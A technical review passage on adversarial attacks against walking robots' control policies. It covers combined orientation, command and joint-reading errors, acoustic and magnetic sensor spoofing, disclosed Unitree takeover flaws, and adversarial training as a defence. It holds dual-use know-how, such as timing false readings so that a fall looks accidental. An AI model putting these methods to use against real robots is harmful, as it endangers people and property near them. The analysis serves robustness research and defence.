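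These results weaken the case for leaving joint readings out of an attack. Shi and colleagues had good reason to ignore encoder noise, which is tiny, but even a very precise encoder can have the wrong zero point. If a robot uses joint angles to locate its feet on a map, this error corrupts both the joint readings and the inputs taken from the map.

### Joint readings as a backup for orientation

Joint readings also contain information about the robot's tilt. In *Blind Dexterity*, Bhatt, Kaidanov and colleagues (2026) trained walking policies for the Unitree G1 with and without an inertial sensor. When the ground presses against a foot, the joints deviate from their target angles, roughly in proportion to the torque. A policy that receives the previous targets and the actual angles can therefore estimate how the ground is pushing on the robot, and from that roughly how the robot is leaning.

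The table gives averages over five training runs in simulation. All three policies also received joint positions and velocities.

| Additional inputs | Survival | Error in walking speed |
|---|---|---|
| Inertial readings and previous targets | 96.1% | 0.337 m/s |
| Previous targets only | 90.4% | 0.387 m/s |
| Neither | 89.1% | 0.441 m/s |

Without inertial readings, the robot failed to survive 9.6 percent of runs, up from 3.9 percent. The policy still kept the real robot balanced when people pushed it. In one simulated test, policies with and without the previous targets received the same strong push, and only the one with them recovered.

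A policy could in principle compare its inertial readings with its joint readings and discount a false tilt. An adversary would then have to falsify both, and a combined attack would do much more harm than either error alone. But Bhatt and colleagues trained their policies without the inertial sensor, which forced the policies to use joint readings. Training with inertial readings that are always accurate does little to teach a policy the comparison. Clean data had the same limitation in Kim and Ghosh's linear model. We therefore can't conclude that an ordinary walking policy would withstand false inertial readings.

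Orientation and joint readings look like the best pair to start with when testing interaction between sensors, because one can partly replace the other. Attacking orientation and terrain heights together would reveal less about redundancy, since the ground's shape alone doesn't determine how the robot is leaning.

### Failures from a single channel

Whatever explains the seven outcomes, "essential" can apply only to that policy and those ranges. Shi and colleagues toppled the simpler blind policy using only force, with a limit of 100 newtons on the trunk. In tests by Maslennikov and colleagues, random noise in the command was enough to make the two-legged TopA fall.

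Two 2026 studies of humanoids support the same conclusion. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), coding agents wrote attacks on a simulated Unitree G1, and false inertial readings alone made it fall. The study didn't limit the false readings to the few degrees allowed in the ANYmal experiments, so its result doesn't contradict the failure of the orientation attack in those experiments.

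Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Accident*, made humanoids collide with obstacles in simulation and on a real G1 by inserting an extra goal before the robot's existing one. The robot could reach either goal safely from its starting position. It collided only because the inserted goal left it in a bad position for the next one. Every sensor reading was correct, and the failures were in a safety filter rather than a walking policy.

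## Tests on real robots and measured sensor errors

Shi and colleagues also attacked a real ANYmal running the policy from the underground competition, on flat ground for safety. They could control the foot forces only in simulation, so for this test they trained an adversary that changed just the command and the orientation estimate. Attacks on this pair also succeeded in the seven-way comparison. The limits on commands and on the change per step stayed the same.

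| Largest orientation error | Simulated robot | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 2° | stays up | stays up |
| 3° | falls | loses its balance |

The experimenters stopped the real robot before it hit the ground, to avoid damage. The hardware test therefore showed a loss of balance rather than a completed fall, and the robot could conceivably still have recovered. However, Shi and colleagues compared the joint movements of the two robots and found them consistent.

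Shi and colleagues don't report how many trials they ran, either in the paper or on their project page. This matters little for the 3-degree attack, since one success proves that the weakness exists outside simulation, but it matters a lot for the 2-degree attack. If the robot stayed up in a single trial, its true failure rate could still be as high as 95 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Ten trials without a failure would lower that limit to 26 percent.

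The 2-degree attack was also a rescaled version of the larger one, so the adversary had apparently not learned the most effective attack within the smaller range. An adversary trained for 2 degrees might succeed where this one failed.

If the two effects add, the original attack exceeded what was needed to cause a fall by less than a third. Let c and o again be the shares of the error needed for a fall that command and orientation error supply at full range, and suppose the command kept its full range in both tests. The 3-degree result then means c + o ≥ 1, and the 2-degree result means c + ⅔o < 1. Orientation error alone failed to cause a fall in simulation, so o is below 1 and c + o must be below 1⅓.

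On the real robot, the adversary's error adds to the estimator's own. If the estimator is off by 1 degree, a 3-degree attack produces a total error of 2 to 4 degrees, depending on the direction. The real robot did the same as the simulated one at both settings, so the estimator's own errors were probably small or harmless during these runs.

The hardware test compares two sizes of the same combined attack. It does not include runs with random errors of up to 3 degrees, or runs that change only the command or only the orientation. So the evidence that searched-for errors are worse than random ones, and that errors in several channels are worse than errors in one, still comes from simulation.

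### How wrong the estimator is

The 3-degree limit is close to the measured error in the robot's own orientation estimate. Shi and colleagues compared ANYmal's estimated orientation as it walked on a flat indoor floor with motion capture, which uses fixed cameras to track the body's true position. The difference peaked at almost 3 degrees. Citing earlier work on state estimation, they add that such errors tend to grow considerably on uneven or slippery ground outdoors, or when something pushes the robot. In later tests of a retrained policy, they treated 5 degrees as a realistic limit.

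From this they conclude that the risk of meeting such failures in operation is "non-negligible". The measurement supports part of that conclusion, because it shows that a real estimator sometimes makes errors as large as those in the attack, even in easy conditions. But we can't infer from a peak how often the error gets that large. The errors that matter are also mainly those in roll and pitch.

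### The right error at the right moment

A tilt error of realistic size causes harm only if it is in a particular direction at a particular point in the stride and coincides with a command that makes the same step worse. The rate limits and smoothing make each signal in the attack look fairly natural on its own, but they don't make the combination likely.

Without an attacker, that combination has to arise by chance. Nobody has published the numbers needed to estimate how often that would happen on this robot, but invented ones can show which factors matter. Suppose the tilt error is close to 3 degrees in a harmful direction 1 percent of the time, the operator gives a harmful kind of command once every 100 seconds, and a quarter of the stride is vulnerable.

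| Assumption | Average walking time between coincidences |
|---|---|
| Errors and commands are independent | 11 hours |
| Large errors are ten times as common just after such a command | 1.1 hours |
| Independent, but three more commands must each match, with a chance of 1 in 10 | 11,000 hours |

The estimates differ by a factor of 10,000, although the size of the error is the same in every row.

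Errors and commands may not be independent, because an accelerometer can't distinguish gravity from the robot's own acceleration. If a robot speeds up sideways at 0.5 m/s², the accelerometer's "down" direction shifts by 2.9 degrees. A good estimator removes most of this error using data from the gyroscope and the legs, but some may remain, and it would appear just when the command changes. Slippery ground could also link errors to commands, because it disturbs the estimator and gives the operator a reason to correct the robot's course.

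In real use, however, this policy rarely fails, so a harmful coincidence every hour or so is implausible. If logs showed 300 hours of walking without a fall from such a coincidence, we could be 95 percent confident that the rate of these falls is below about one in 100 hours, for the same mix of terrain and operators.

Better data would pair the estimated orientation with the true one at every step and include the commands and the time of each foot's touchdown. Experimenters could replay the recorded errors and commands in simulation and count the falls, then repeat the test with the errors shifted by a few seconds relative to the commands. If the shifted recordings caused fewer falls, natural errors and commands would be coinciding in harmful ways more often than chance predicts. The replay would be approximate because the errors came from a robot moving slightly differently from the simulated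 one.

An adversary could also use such recordings. If it could choose only when each recorded stretch of error begins, every error would be one that the estimator had really made, and most of the argument about realism would be about the timing.

### The choice to ignore joint errors

Shi and colleagues attacked the orientation estimate but not the joint readings because, they write, modern encoders "exhibit negligible errors". This claim has weaker support than the orientation errors, which they measured on the robot itself. For the encoders, they cite a general page on resolution, accuracy and repeatability by Dynapar, an encoder manufacturer.

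A manufacturer's figures describe the encoder, but the policy needs the position of the leg. The encoder reading can differ from the leg's position if the zero point is wrong or if parts between the encoder and the leg bend under load. Neither error looks like noise, so a test with rapidly changing errors would not reproduce them.

Joint errors can distort the estimated body velocity as well as the terrain heights, because estimators for legged robots commonly use joint angles to calculate how the trunk moves relative to a foot on the ground. Leaving joint errors out was reasonable for a first study of natural sensor noise. The accuracy of joint sensors doesn't justify leaving them out of a study of deliberate attacks, because an intruder who can overwrite sensor readings can overwrite precise ones just as easily.

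### Interference from outside the robot

An attacker could try to cause such errors by physically disturbing the sensors, but there is very little research on this for legged robots. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* draws on 15 sources with direct validation on four-legged robots and 74 from neighbouring fields such as cars and drones. The four direct studies named in its introduction are about stable remote control, software flaws in two makes of robot, and a jailbreak. None of these four is about false inertial or lidar readings.

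The same survey rates the tolerance of four-legged robots to sensor attacks as very low, which it defines as losing stability in under 50 milliseconds. This rating can't be right for small errors, because within the limits that Shi and colleagues set, an orientation error grows by less than 1 degree in 50 milliseconds, and the real ANYmal stayed up with errors of up to 2 degrees.

Sound is the best-known way to disturb an inertial sensor. At the right pitch, it makes the sensor's tiny moving parts vibrate. *Siren Song* (2025), a study of virtual and augmented reality headsets, models the reading as the true acceleration plus an acoustic term. That term is a fast vibration that should average out to zero, but the sensor takes samples at intervals, so a vibration slightly out of step with the sampling can look like a slow movement, much as a wheel in a film can seem to turn backwards. A weakness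 in the amplifier can instead turn the vibration into a constant offset. In the experiments, sound shifted the accelerometer readings of real headsets, which, unlike legged robots, don't have to balance.

*Banshee* (2026) covers sound attacks on the gyroscope in a drone camera's gimbal, the motorised mount that steadies the camera. The attacks make the tracking system follow a different object. A soundproof housing is one defence, but it adds weight and cost, and a strong sound may still get through. Another defence compares the gyroscope's readings with the movement visible in the camera images, which normally agree but differ under attack. The system can then limit how fast the gimbal turns, which made the attacks less successful. A walking robot could make the same comparison, but responding would be harder because it must keep balancing while it works out which sensor is wrong.

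The effect of a false gyroscope reading on a balancing machine is clearest in work on drones. In *Blind Spot in Sensor Fusion*, Han and Kim simulated a hovering quadcopter and added a constant error to its gyroscope or accelerometer. They chose the two errors to have the same physical effect over the first second and ran 50 flights with each.

| | Gyroscope | Accelerometer |
|---|---|---|
| Added error | 0.06 rad/s | 0.6 m/s² |
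| Time until the estimator's correction begins | 2.46 s | 0.14 s |
| Largest distance off course | 404.5 m | 2.2 m |

The gyroscope error did more harm because it reached the motor controller immediately, while the estimator could only infer it later from the drone's drift relative to GPS. The drone's average tilt over the 50 gyroscope flights reached 38 degrees after 9 seconds.

The ANYmal policy also receives the body's turning rates directly, as part of its body-velocity inputs. A gyroscope error of 0.06 rad/s would make those rates wrong immediately and, if uncorrected, would put the tilt estimate off by 3.4 degrees after one second. One disturbed sensor would then falsify two groups of inputs in a consistent way. In Shi and colleagues' attack the turning rates were correct, so a policy could in principle have detected that they didn't match the false tilt. The drone figures don't apply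 to legged robots, though, because a legged robot can correct its tilt from gravity and its planted feet without waiting for GPS.

Han and Kim also trained an attack policy that uses only what an observer outside the drone can measure. It steered drones into a target region with a 10-metre radius in 85.1 percent of attempts, and they also redirected a real drone. However, they assumed that an attacker could alter the gyroscope reading, and they describe the result as an upper bound, not a complete physical attack. Steering a drone over many seconds also tolerates more timing error than disturbing a legged robot at the right part of its stride.

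Lidar can also record false points if it registers light from another source as a reflection. On a walking robot, those points would change the terrain heights around the feet only if the mapping program did not filter them out.

In the most recent physical attack, which involved a legged robot that wasn't walking, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (*PhantomTac*, 2026) fooled magnetic touch sensors with thin magnets hidden under a sticker. Such a sensor measures force by tracking a small magnet inside a soft pad. It compares neighbouring magnetic readings to cancel outside fields, which works for distant sources because their fields are nearly uniform across the sensor. The field of a magnet a few millimetres away varies too much to cancel.

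Zhang and colleagues mounted a touch sensor on the back of a Unitree G1's hand and moved the arm along a fixed path towards a vase. Normally the arm stopped on contact. With one arrangement of magnets it stopped before touching anything, and with the opposite arrangement it pushed the vase over. They measured their success rate of more than 95 percent on a small robot arm gripping a box, not on the G1. The G1 test did not examine balance, and none of the walking policies discussed so far uses a touch sensor on the hand.

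Zhang and colleagues propose, but don't test, a defence in which the controller would accept a contact only if the motor current, joint torque or speed of the movement also changed. An attacker would then need a combined attack that falsifies at least two channels consistently, which a magnet can't do.

### An intruder in the software

A physical attacker needs a separate method for each kind of sensor and has to coordinate them several times a second. Attacking through software is much simpler, because every channel passes through it on the way to the policy. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes robots as networks of programs that pass sensor data to one another and on to the motors. An intruder who controls the computer that runs the policy could rewrite the tilt, joint readings, terrain heights and command in the same step. They could also read the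 true values first, which a learned adversary needs to time its errors.

Security researchers have twice shown that outsiders can gain this kind of control over Unitree robots. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth interface used to set up the robots' Wi-Fi. According to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, the flaw gave an attacker complete control of the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1, and an infected robot could infect others nearby. NVD's *CVE-2025-35027*, in the US government's vulnerability database, attributes the flaw to firmware that these models share.

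In August 2026, Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more ways to break into the G1. One starts over Bluetooth and gives an attacker full control of the computer that controls locomotion, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). The other reaches the robot's internal message system without a login, according to *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), a record published by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE. Unitree closed one part of the Bluetooth route, a missing ownership check in its cloud service, within about two months of the report. At the time of disclosure, The Hacker News could not confirm a firmware version that fixes either flaw.

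Laflamme reports that an intruder who captured a G1 could, among other things, "tamper with perception and movement logic" and disable collision detection (quoted in Paganini, 2026, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*). These possibilities follow from full control of the robot and are not results of an experiment on a walking robot. Laflamme tested the attack's spread from robot to robot on only two machines in the same room.

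*Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) describes the Go2's operator link, which carries video and telemetry from the robot and motion commands to it. An intruder who took over this link could watch the robot's state and choose commands to match, but couldn't falsify its sensor readings. The attack would be limited to commands, and command-only attacks failed against the ANYmal policy in the seven-way comparison.

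Few published studies report attacks on real, moving legged robots. Shi and colleagues made ANYmal lose its balance, and Bao and colleagues made a G1 collide with obstacles by inserting a false goal. In both cases the experimenters worked on their own robots and didn't have to break in. In 2025, Mayoral-Vilches quoted a review of 89 studies that found that "no major, publicly documented cyberattacks" had targeted humanoids.

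An intruder with full control could switch off the motors, so they would have little need for a timed 3-degree error. Small errors would be useful mainly for making a fall look like an accident, or for getting past a program that checks whether readings are plausible. The limits in Shi and colleagues' attack would then describe how much an intruder can change the readings before the changes stand out from the estimator's normal errors. Comparing the tilt estimate with the joint readings would make such changes harder to hide, if the check runs on a computer the intruder doesn't control.

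## Training against attacks: what the repaired controllers show

A weakness found in simulation could be a quirk of the simulator that no real robot shares. One way to check is to retrain the robot against the attack. If the weakness is real, retraining should remove it and also help the robot in situations the adversary never produced, such as real slippery ground. A robot that resists only the attack it trained against has learned much less.

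Extra training can improve a controller by itself, so gains from training against attacks need a comparison. In the motor-error experiments by Ayabe and colleagues, extra training without errors accounted for part of the gain on two of the three simulated robots. The cleanest comparison is with a copy of the policy that gets the same amount of extra training with random disturbances only. Shi and colleagues don't report this comparison for ANYmal.

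### Repairing the ANYmal policy

Shi and colleagues resumed training the finished competition policy with the same reward. In each simulated run, the robot had a 5 percent chance of facing a learned adversary that could alter the command, the orientation estimate and the forces on the feet. Otherwise it faced the usual random disturbances.

Using an adversary in even 5 percent of training runs greatly changes the average reward that training maximises. Suppose a fall reduces the reward by 100 points, and random disturbances produce a particular sequence that causes a fall once in a million runs. That sequence lowers the average by 0.0001 points, too little to affect training. An adversary that appears in 5 percent of runs and causes a fall each time lowers it by 5 points. Shi and colleagues kept the share small because a policy that faces the adversary too often becomes overcautious.

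They then trained new adversaries against the repaired policy. These failed with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, both in simulation and on the real robot. Before the repair, the real robot had lost its balance at 3 degrees. It also stayed up when an operator pushed it during the test. But the adversary's foot forces exist only in simulation, and the operator's pushes were not coordinated with the false readings, so the real robot never faced the full three-part attack.

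An overcautious policy would probably follow its speed commands less closely. Shi and colleagues measured how the repair changed walking on four terrains.

| Terrain | Change in average tracking error (m/s) | Change in average joint torque (Nm) |
|---|---|---|
| Stairs | +0.008 | +0.26 |
| Random stones | +0.006 | −0.26 |
| Flat | +0.002 | +0.42 |
| Rough | −0.006 | −1.76 |

The largest change in tracking error is 1.6 percent of a walking speed of 0.5 m/s, and torque rose on two terrains and fell on the other two. The repair therefore seems to have done very little harm to ordinary walking.

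The repair also helped outside the simulator. On a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, the robot quickly lost its balance under the original policy when people disturbed it, but recovered under the repaired one. The repaired robot also walked over slippery ditches, sand and steep mountain paths. These tests are the best evidence that the attack had exposed a real weakness in ANYmal's policy, though Shi and colleagues present them as demonstrations, without success rates. The whiteboard test also partly resembles the repaired policy's training, because the adversary's foot forces imitate slipping.

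Shi and colleagues repaired the policy using only the combined, three-part adversary, so their results don't show that training has to involve several modalities. The single-channel adversaries had failed to topple the original policy, but training against them might still have made it steadier. An experimenter could test this by repairing separate copies of the policy, one against each single-channel adversary and one against the combined adversary, with equal training, and then attacking every copy with new combined adversaries.

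### Repairing one side at a time

A smaller experiment shows how narrow a repair can be. When Shi and colleagues first attacked their blind policy with pushes, the adversary could push sideways in only one direction. They retrained the policy against those pushes and then trained a new adversary that could push both ways. The new adversary made the robot fall again, mostly with pushes in the direction the first one couldn't use.

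In a second version, the researchers deliberately left sideways pushes out of the random training by keeping every push within 45 degrees of straight ahead or straight behind. The first adversary toppled the robot by pushing it to one side. After a repair, the robot withstood stronger pushes to that side but remained weak on the other. A second adversary found this weakness, and a second repair made the robot more resistant on both sides.

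Shi and colleagues measured the improvement by finding the smallest constant push that toppled the robot in each direction. Unlike the adversary's pushes, a constant push doesn't vary with the robot's steps, so the repairs also helped against a kind of disturbance the adversary had not used.

ANYmal's left and right sides are nearly identical, yet training against attacks on one side did not protect the other. An ordinary network has no built-in rule that the two sides should behave alike. In their humanoid study, Zhang and colleagues add such a rule by penalizing, during training, any difference between the policy's output and the mirrored output for the mirrored situation. This should make a repair on one side apply to the other, but most weaknesses have no mirror image that would show where to find the next one.

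### What a failed new attack proves

In the push example, the direction that still needed testing was obvious, but nobody can list the possible weaknesses of the competition policy, which has 341 inputs. Each adversary's training run tends to settle on one attack, so a repair may remove the weakness that the first adversary found and leave others. Shi and colleagues describe only one round of repair for this policy and don't report how many new adversaries they trained against the repaired version.

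Suppose, as an invented example, that we think there is an 80 percent chance that the repaired policy still has a weakness within the limits, and that a search finds an existing weakness half the time. After one failed search the chance is still 67 percent, and after five independent failures it is 11 percent. If the search method always overlooks the same kind of attack, five runs would give little more evidence than one run.

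The search may also work less well on a repaired policy, because a steadier robot gives the adversary fewer near-falls to learn from. A harder test would train the new adversaries for longer, try several sets of reward weights, and start some runs from the old adversary's network. Even then, the result would apply only to the channels attacked. No learned adversary has fed the repaired ANYmal policy false joint readings or terrain heights.

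### Constant and selective attacks during training

Zhang and colleagues train their humanoid in alternating rounds of attack and repair. They hold the walking policy fixed while the attacker learns, then hold the attacker fixed while the walking policy learns, and repeat. In their 2026 version, the policy trained this way had a 95.7 percent success rate under the learned attack in simulation, compared with 0.0 percent for a policy trained with random disturbances. Success under random disturbances also rose, from 94.4 to 97.4 percent.

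It is unclear whether the attacker in this test was a new one, trained against the finished policy. If it was the attacker from training, the 95.7 percent measures resistance to an attacker the policy had already faced, which is weaker evidence than the failure of new attacks on ANYmal.

Zhang and colleagues also trained walking policies at four disturbance levels, some against the selective attacker and some against a persistent one that disturbs every step. As the level rose, the policies trained against the selective attacker lost less reward than the others. Policies trained against the persistent attacker were worse at undisturbed walking than the policy trained only with random disturbances.

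Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that a constant attack keeps the robot in states it would rarely reach otherwise, so it learns a cautious way of moving that suits those states. Attacking too rarely doesn't help either. For whole-body movements, raising the attacker's penalty per strike from 0.001 to 0.1 improved the trained policy, but raising it to 10 made the policy worse because the attacker hardly acted. Shi and colleagues had found the same trade-off, but they limited the share of runs with an adversary instead of the share of steps.

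### The real humanoid

In the hardware test, Zhang and colleagues had the Unitree G1 cross five terrains 20 times with each policy. The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated here with Wilson's method from the number of successes.

| Terrain | Trained with random disturbances | Trained against the selective attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Stairs | 45% (26–66%) | 85% (64–95%) |
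| Slopes | 55% (34–74%) | 90% (70–97%) |
| Gravel | 70% (48–85%) | 90% (70–97%) |
| Sand | 70% (48–85%) | 90% (70–97%) |
| Grass | 80% (58–92%) | 95% (76–99%) |

With so few trials, only the differences on stairs and slopes are hard to attribute to chance (p = 0.02 and 0.03 in Fisher's exact test). On grass, the two policies differ by only three successes. But the attack-trained policy did better in all five comparisons. Overall, it succeeded in 90 of 100 trials and the other policy in 64, a difference of 26 points (95 percent interval about 15 to 37).

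The 2026 version gives similar rates from five groups of ten trials per terrain. Success rose from 47 to 84 percent on stairs, 54 to 90 on slopes, 71 to 93 on gravel, 73 to 90 on sand and 82 to 95 on grass. These figures don't quite fit the stated number of trials, because fifty pass-or-fail trials can only produce even percentages and five of the ten figures are odd. For example, 47 percent would be 23.5 successes. The 20-trial results are therefore safer to use. The 40 percent improvement reported in the 2026 abstract is relative, since average success rose by 25 points, from 65 to 90 percent.

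The versions differ more on simulated walking without disturbances. In the 2025 version, attack training lowered the average speed error by 5 percent, from 0.206 to 0.195 m/s. In the 2026 version, it lowered the error by 24 percent, from 0.25 to 0.19 m/s. Attack training did not make ordinary walking worse in either version.

The trials on the real G1 tested how well it walked over difficult ground, without any attacks. They support the idea that training against attacks also helps when there is no attack, but they can't show how well the real robot would resist one. The randomly trained policy often tripped where two terrains met, on thin ridges that the robot's terrain map missed. The attacker had distorted terrain heights during training, which may have helped the policy trained against attacks at these places. But the attacker also changed body readings, joint targets and motor strength,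 and Zhang and colleagues did not train a policy against any one of these alone. The hardware results therefore don't show whether attacking several channels made the training more useful.

### Random torques that depend on the robot's state

Training without an adversary may provide some of the same benefit. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) disturb the robot with a small, untrained neural network whose weights they draw at random at the start of each simulated run. The network converts the robot's state into extra joint torques of up to 50 newton-metres and forces on the trunk of up to 80 newtons. Half the simulated robots receive these disturbances.

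The idea comes from the equation of motion. Changing a robot's mass, friction or motor strength changes how it accelerates, and a suitable extra torque would have the same effect:

inertia + velocity effects + gravity + contact = policy's torque + extra torque(state)

The terms on the left describe the robot with its standard settings. Domain randomization can produce only the extra torques the simulator's formulas allow. Random networks produce a wider variety, which can imitate effects the simulator leaves out, such as springy joints.

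These disturbances fall between random noise and a learned attack. The network's weights are fixed during a run, so similar states produce similar disturbances from stride to stride, whereas independent noise would tend to cancel out. However, the network is not optimized to produce the most harmful disturbance.

Cha and colleagues tested policies for TOCABI, a two-legged robot that is 1.8 metres tall and weighs 100 kg, in 2,048 simulated runs per condition.

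| Training | Success within the usual random ranges | Success with ranges 10% wider |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 94.1% | 89.5% |
| Random torque networks | 99.7% | 98.4% |

The domain randomization policy had an advantage in the first column because it had trained on those ranges, but it still did worse. On a real gym mat 6 cm thick, every policy trained with domain randomization fell, while every policy trained with the torque networks kept walking.

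The torque-trained policies had no noise on their sensor readings during training, but the simulated test included it. There is a reason why practice with wrong torques might help against wrong readings. A false reading affects the robot only through the policy's output. If the policy has no memory and sets joint targets, an error d in its input o changes the torque by

kₚ × [π(o + d) − π(o)]

If d depends only on the robot's state, this change does too, so some torque disturbance would have exactly the same effect as the sensor attack. But a random network is very unlikely to produce that disturbance, and TOCABI's policy also has a memory that false readings can corrupt. Cha and colleagues did not test their policies against a learned attack, and the G1 results show that success under random disturbances doesn't guarantee success against a learned attack.

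### Ignoring a faulty camera

Removing suspicious readings before they reach a policy can also protect it. In *PROOF*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) developed this kind of fallback for a four-legged Unitree Go2 with a depth camera. They first trained a policy in simulation with an accurate terrain map. On ordinary ground, they blanked out the map in 40 percent of runs so that the policy also learned to walk blind. A second policy then learned to imitate the first using depth images, which were sometimes corrupted for up to 5 seconds at a time. During those bursts, it had to copy the first policy's blind walking.

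A small network called the gate scores each image's reliability from 0 to 1. When the score drops below 0.5, the gate replaces the terrain information with zeros until the score reaches 0.8. The gap between the two thresholds keeps the gate from switching back and forth.

On simulated upward stairs with badly corrupted images, the full system succeeded in 95 percent of runs. A version without the gate and its uncertainty estimate succeeded in 73 percent, and a version trained without blind walking succeeded in none. Most of the protection therefore came from the blind-walking training. On the real robot, Wang and colleagues tested six kinds of corruption, including a covered lens, a flashlight and a waving mirror, on flat ground and stairs. The robot succeeded in 173 of 180 trials, and five of the seven failures came from motion blur on stairs.

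Wang and colleagues tested simple and random corruptions but did not search for the most harmful image. In simulation, the gate missed 3 percent of corrupted steps for kinds of corruption used in training and 24 percent for new kinds. An adversary would look for images that seem normal. Halving every terrain height, as the attack on the G1 can do, produces a believable picture of a lower step. Blurred images also still resemble terrain, which may be why they were harder to detect.

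With the gate closed, the robot relies only on its inertial sensor and joint encoders, so the fallback depends on those readings being correct. Features from these body readings also help determine whether the gate closes. If an attacker falsified both the body readings and the images, the gate might stay open and let false terrain information through. False body readings alone might close the gate while the images are good. Closing it would be most dangerous in front of a gap, because Wang and colleagues trained blind walking only on ordinary ground, and a robot can't aim a jump at an edge it doesn't detect.

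An attacker could also exploit the fallback by shining a light into the camera and then falsifying the tilt estimate. In the hardware trials, the light alone did little harm, but with both attacks the robot would meet the next step blind and with a wrong tilt estimate. Wang and colleagues add random noise to the body readings in training, so the policy has practised walking blind with small errors in those readings, but not with errors timed to coincide with the loss of the camera.

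A second fallback could cover the inertial sensor, since the humanoids of Bhatt and colleagues could walk using their joint readings instead. But if the camera and the inertial sensor both fail, the robot has only its joint readings left, and an attacker who can falsify those too leaves it with no reliable input. Tests that corrupt one channel at a time would never cover this case.
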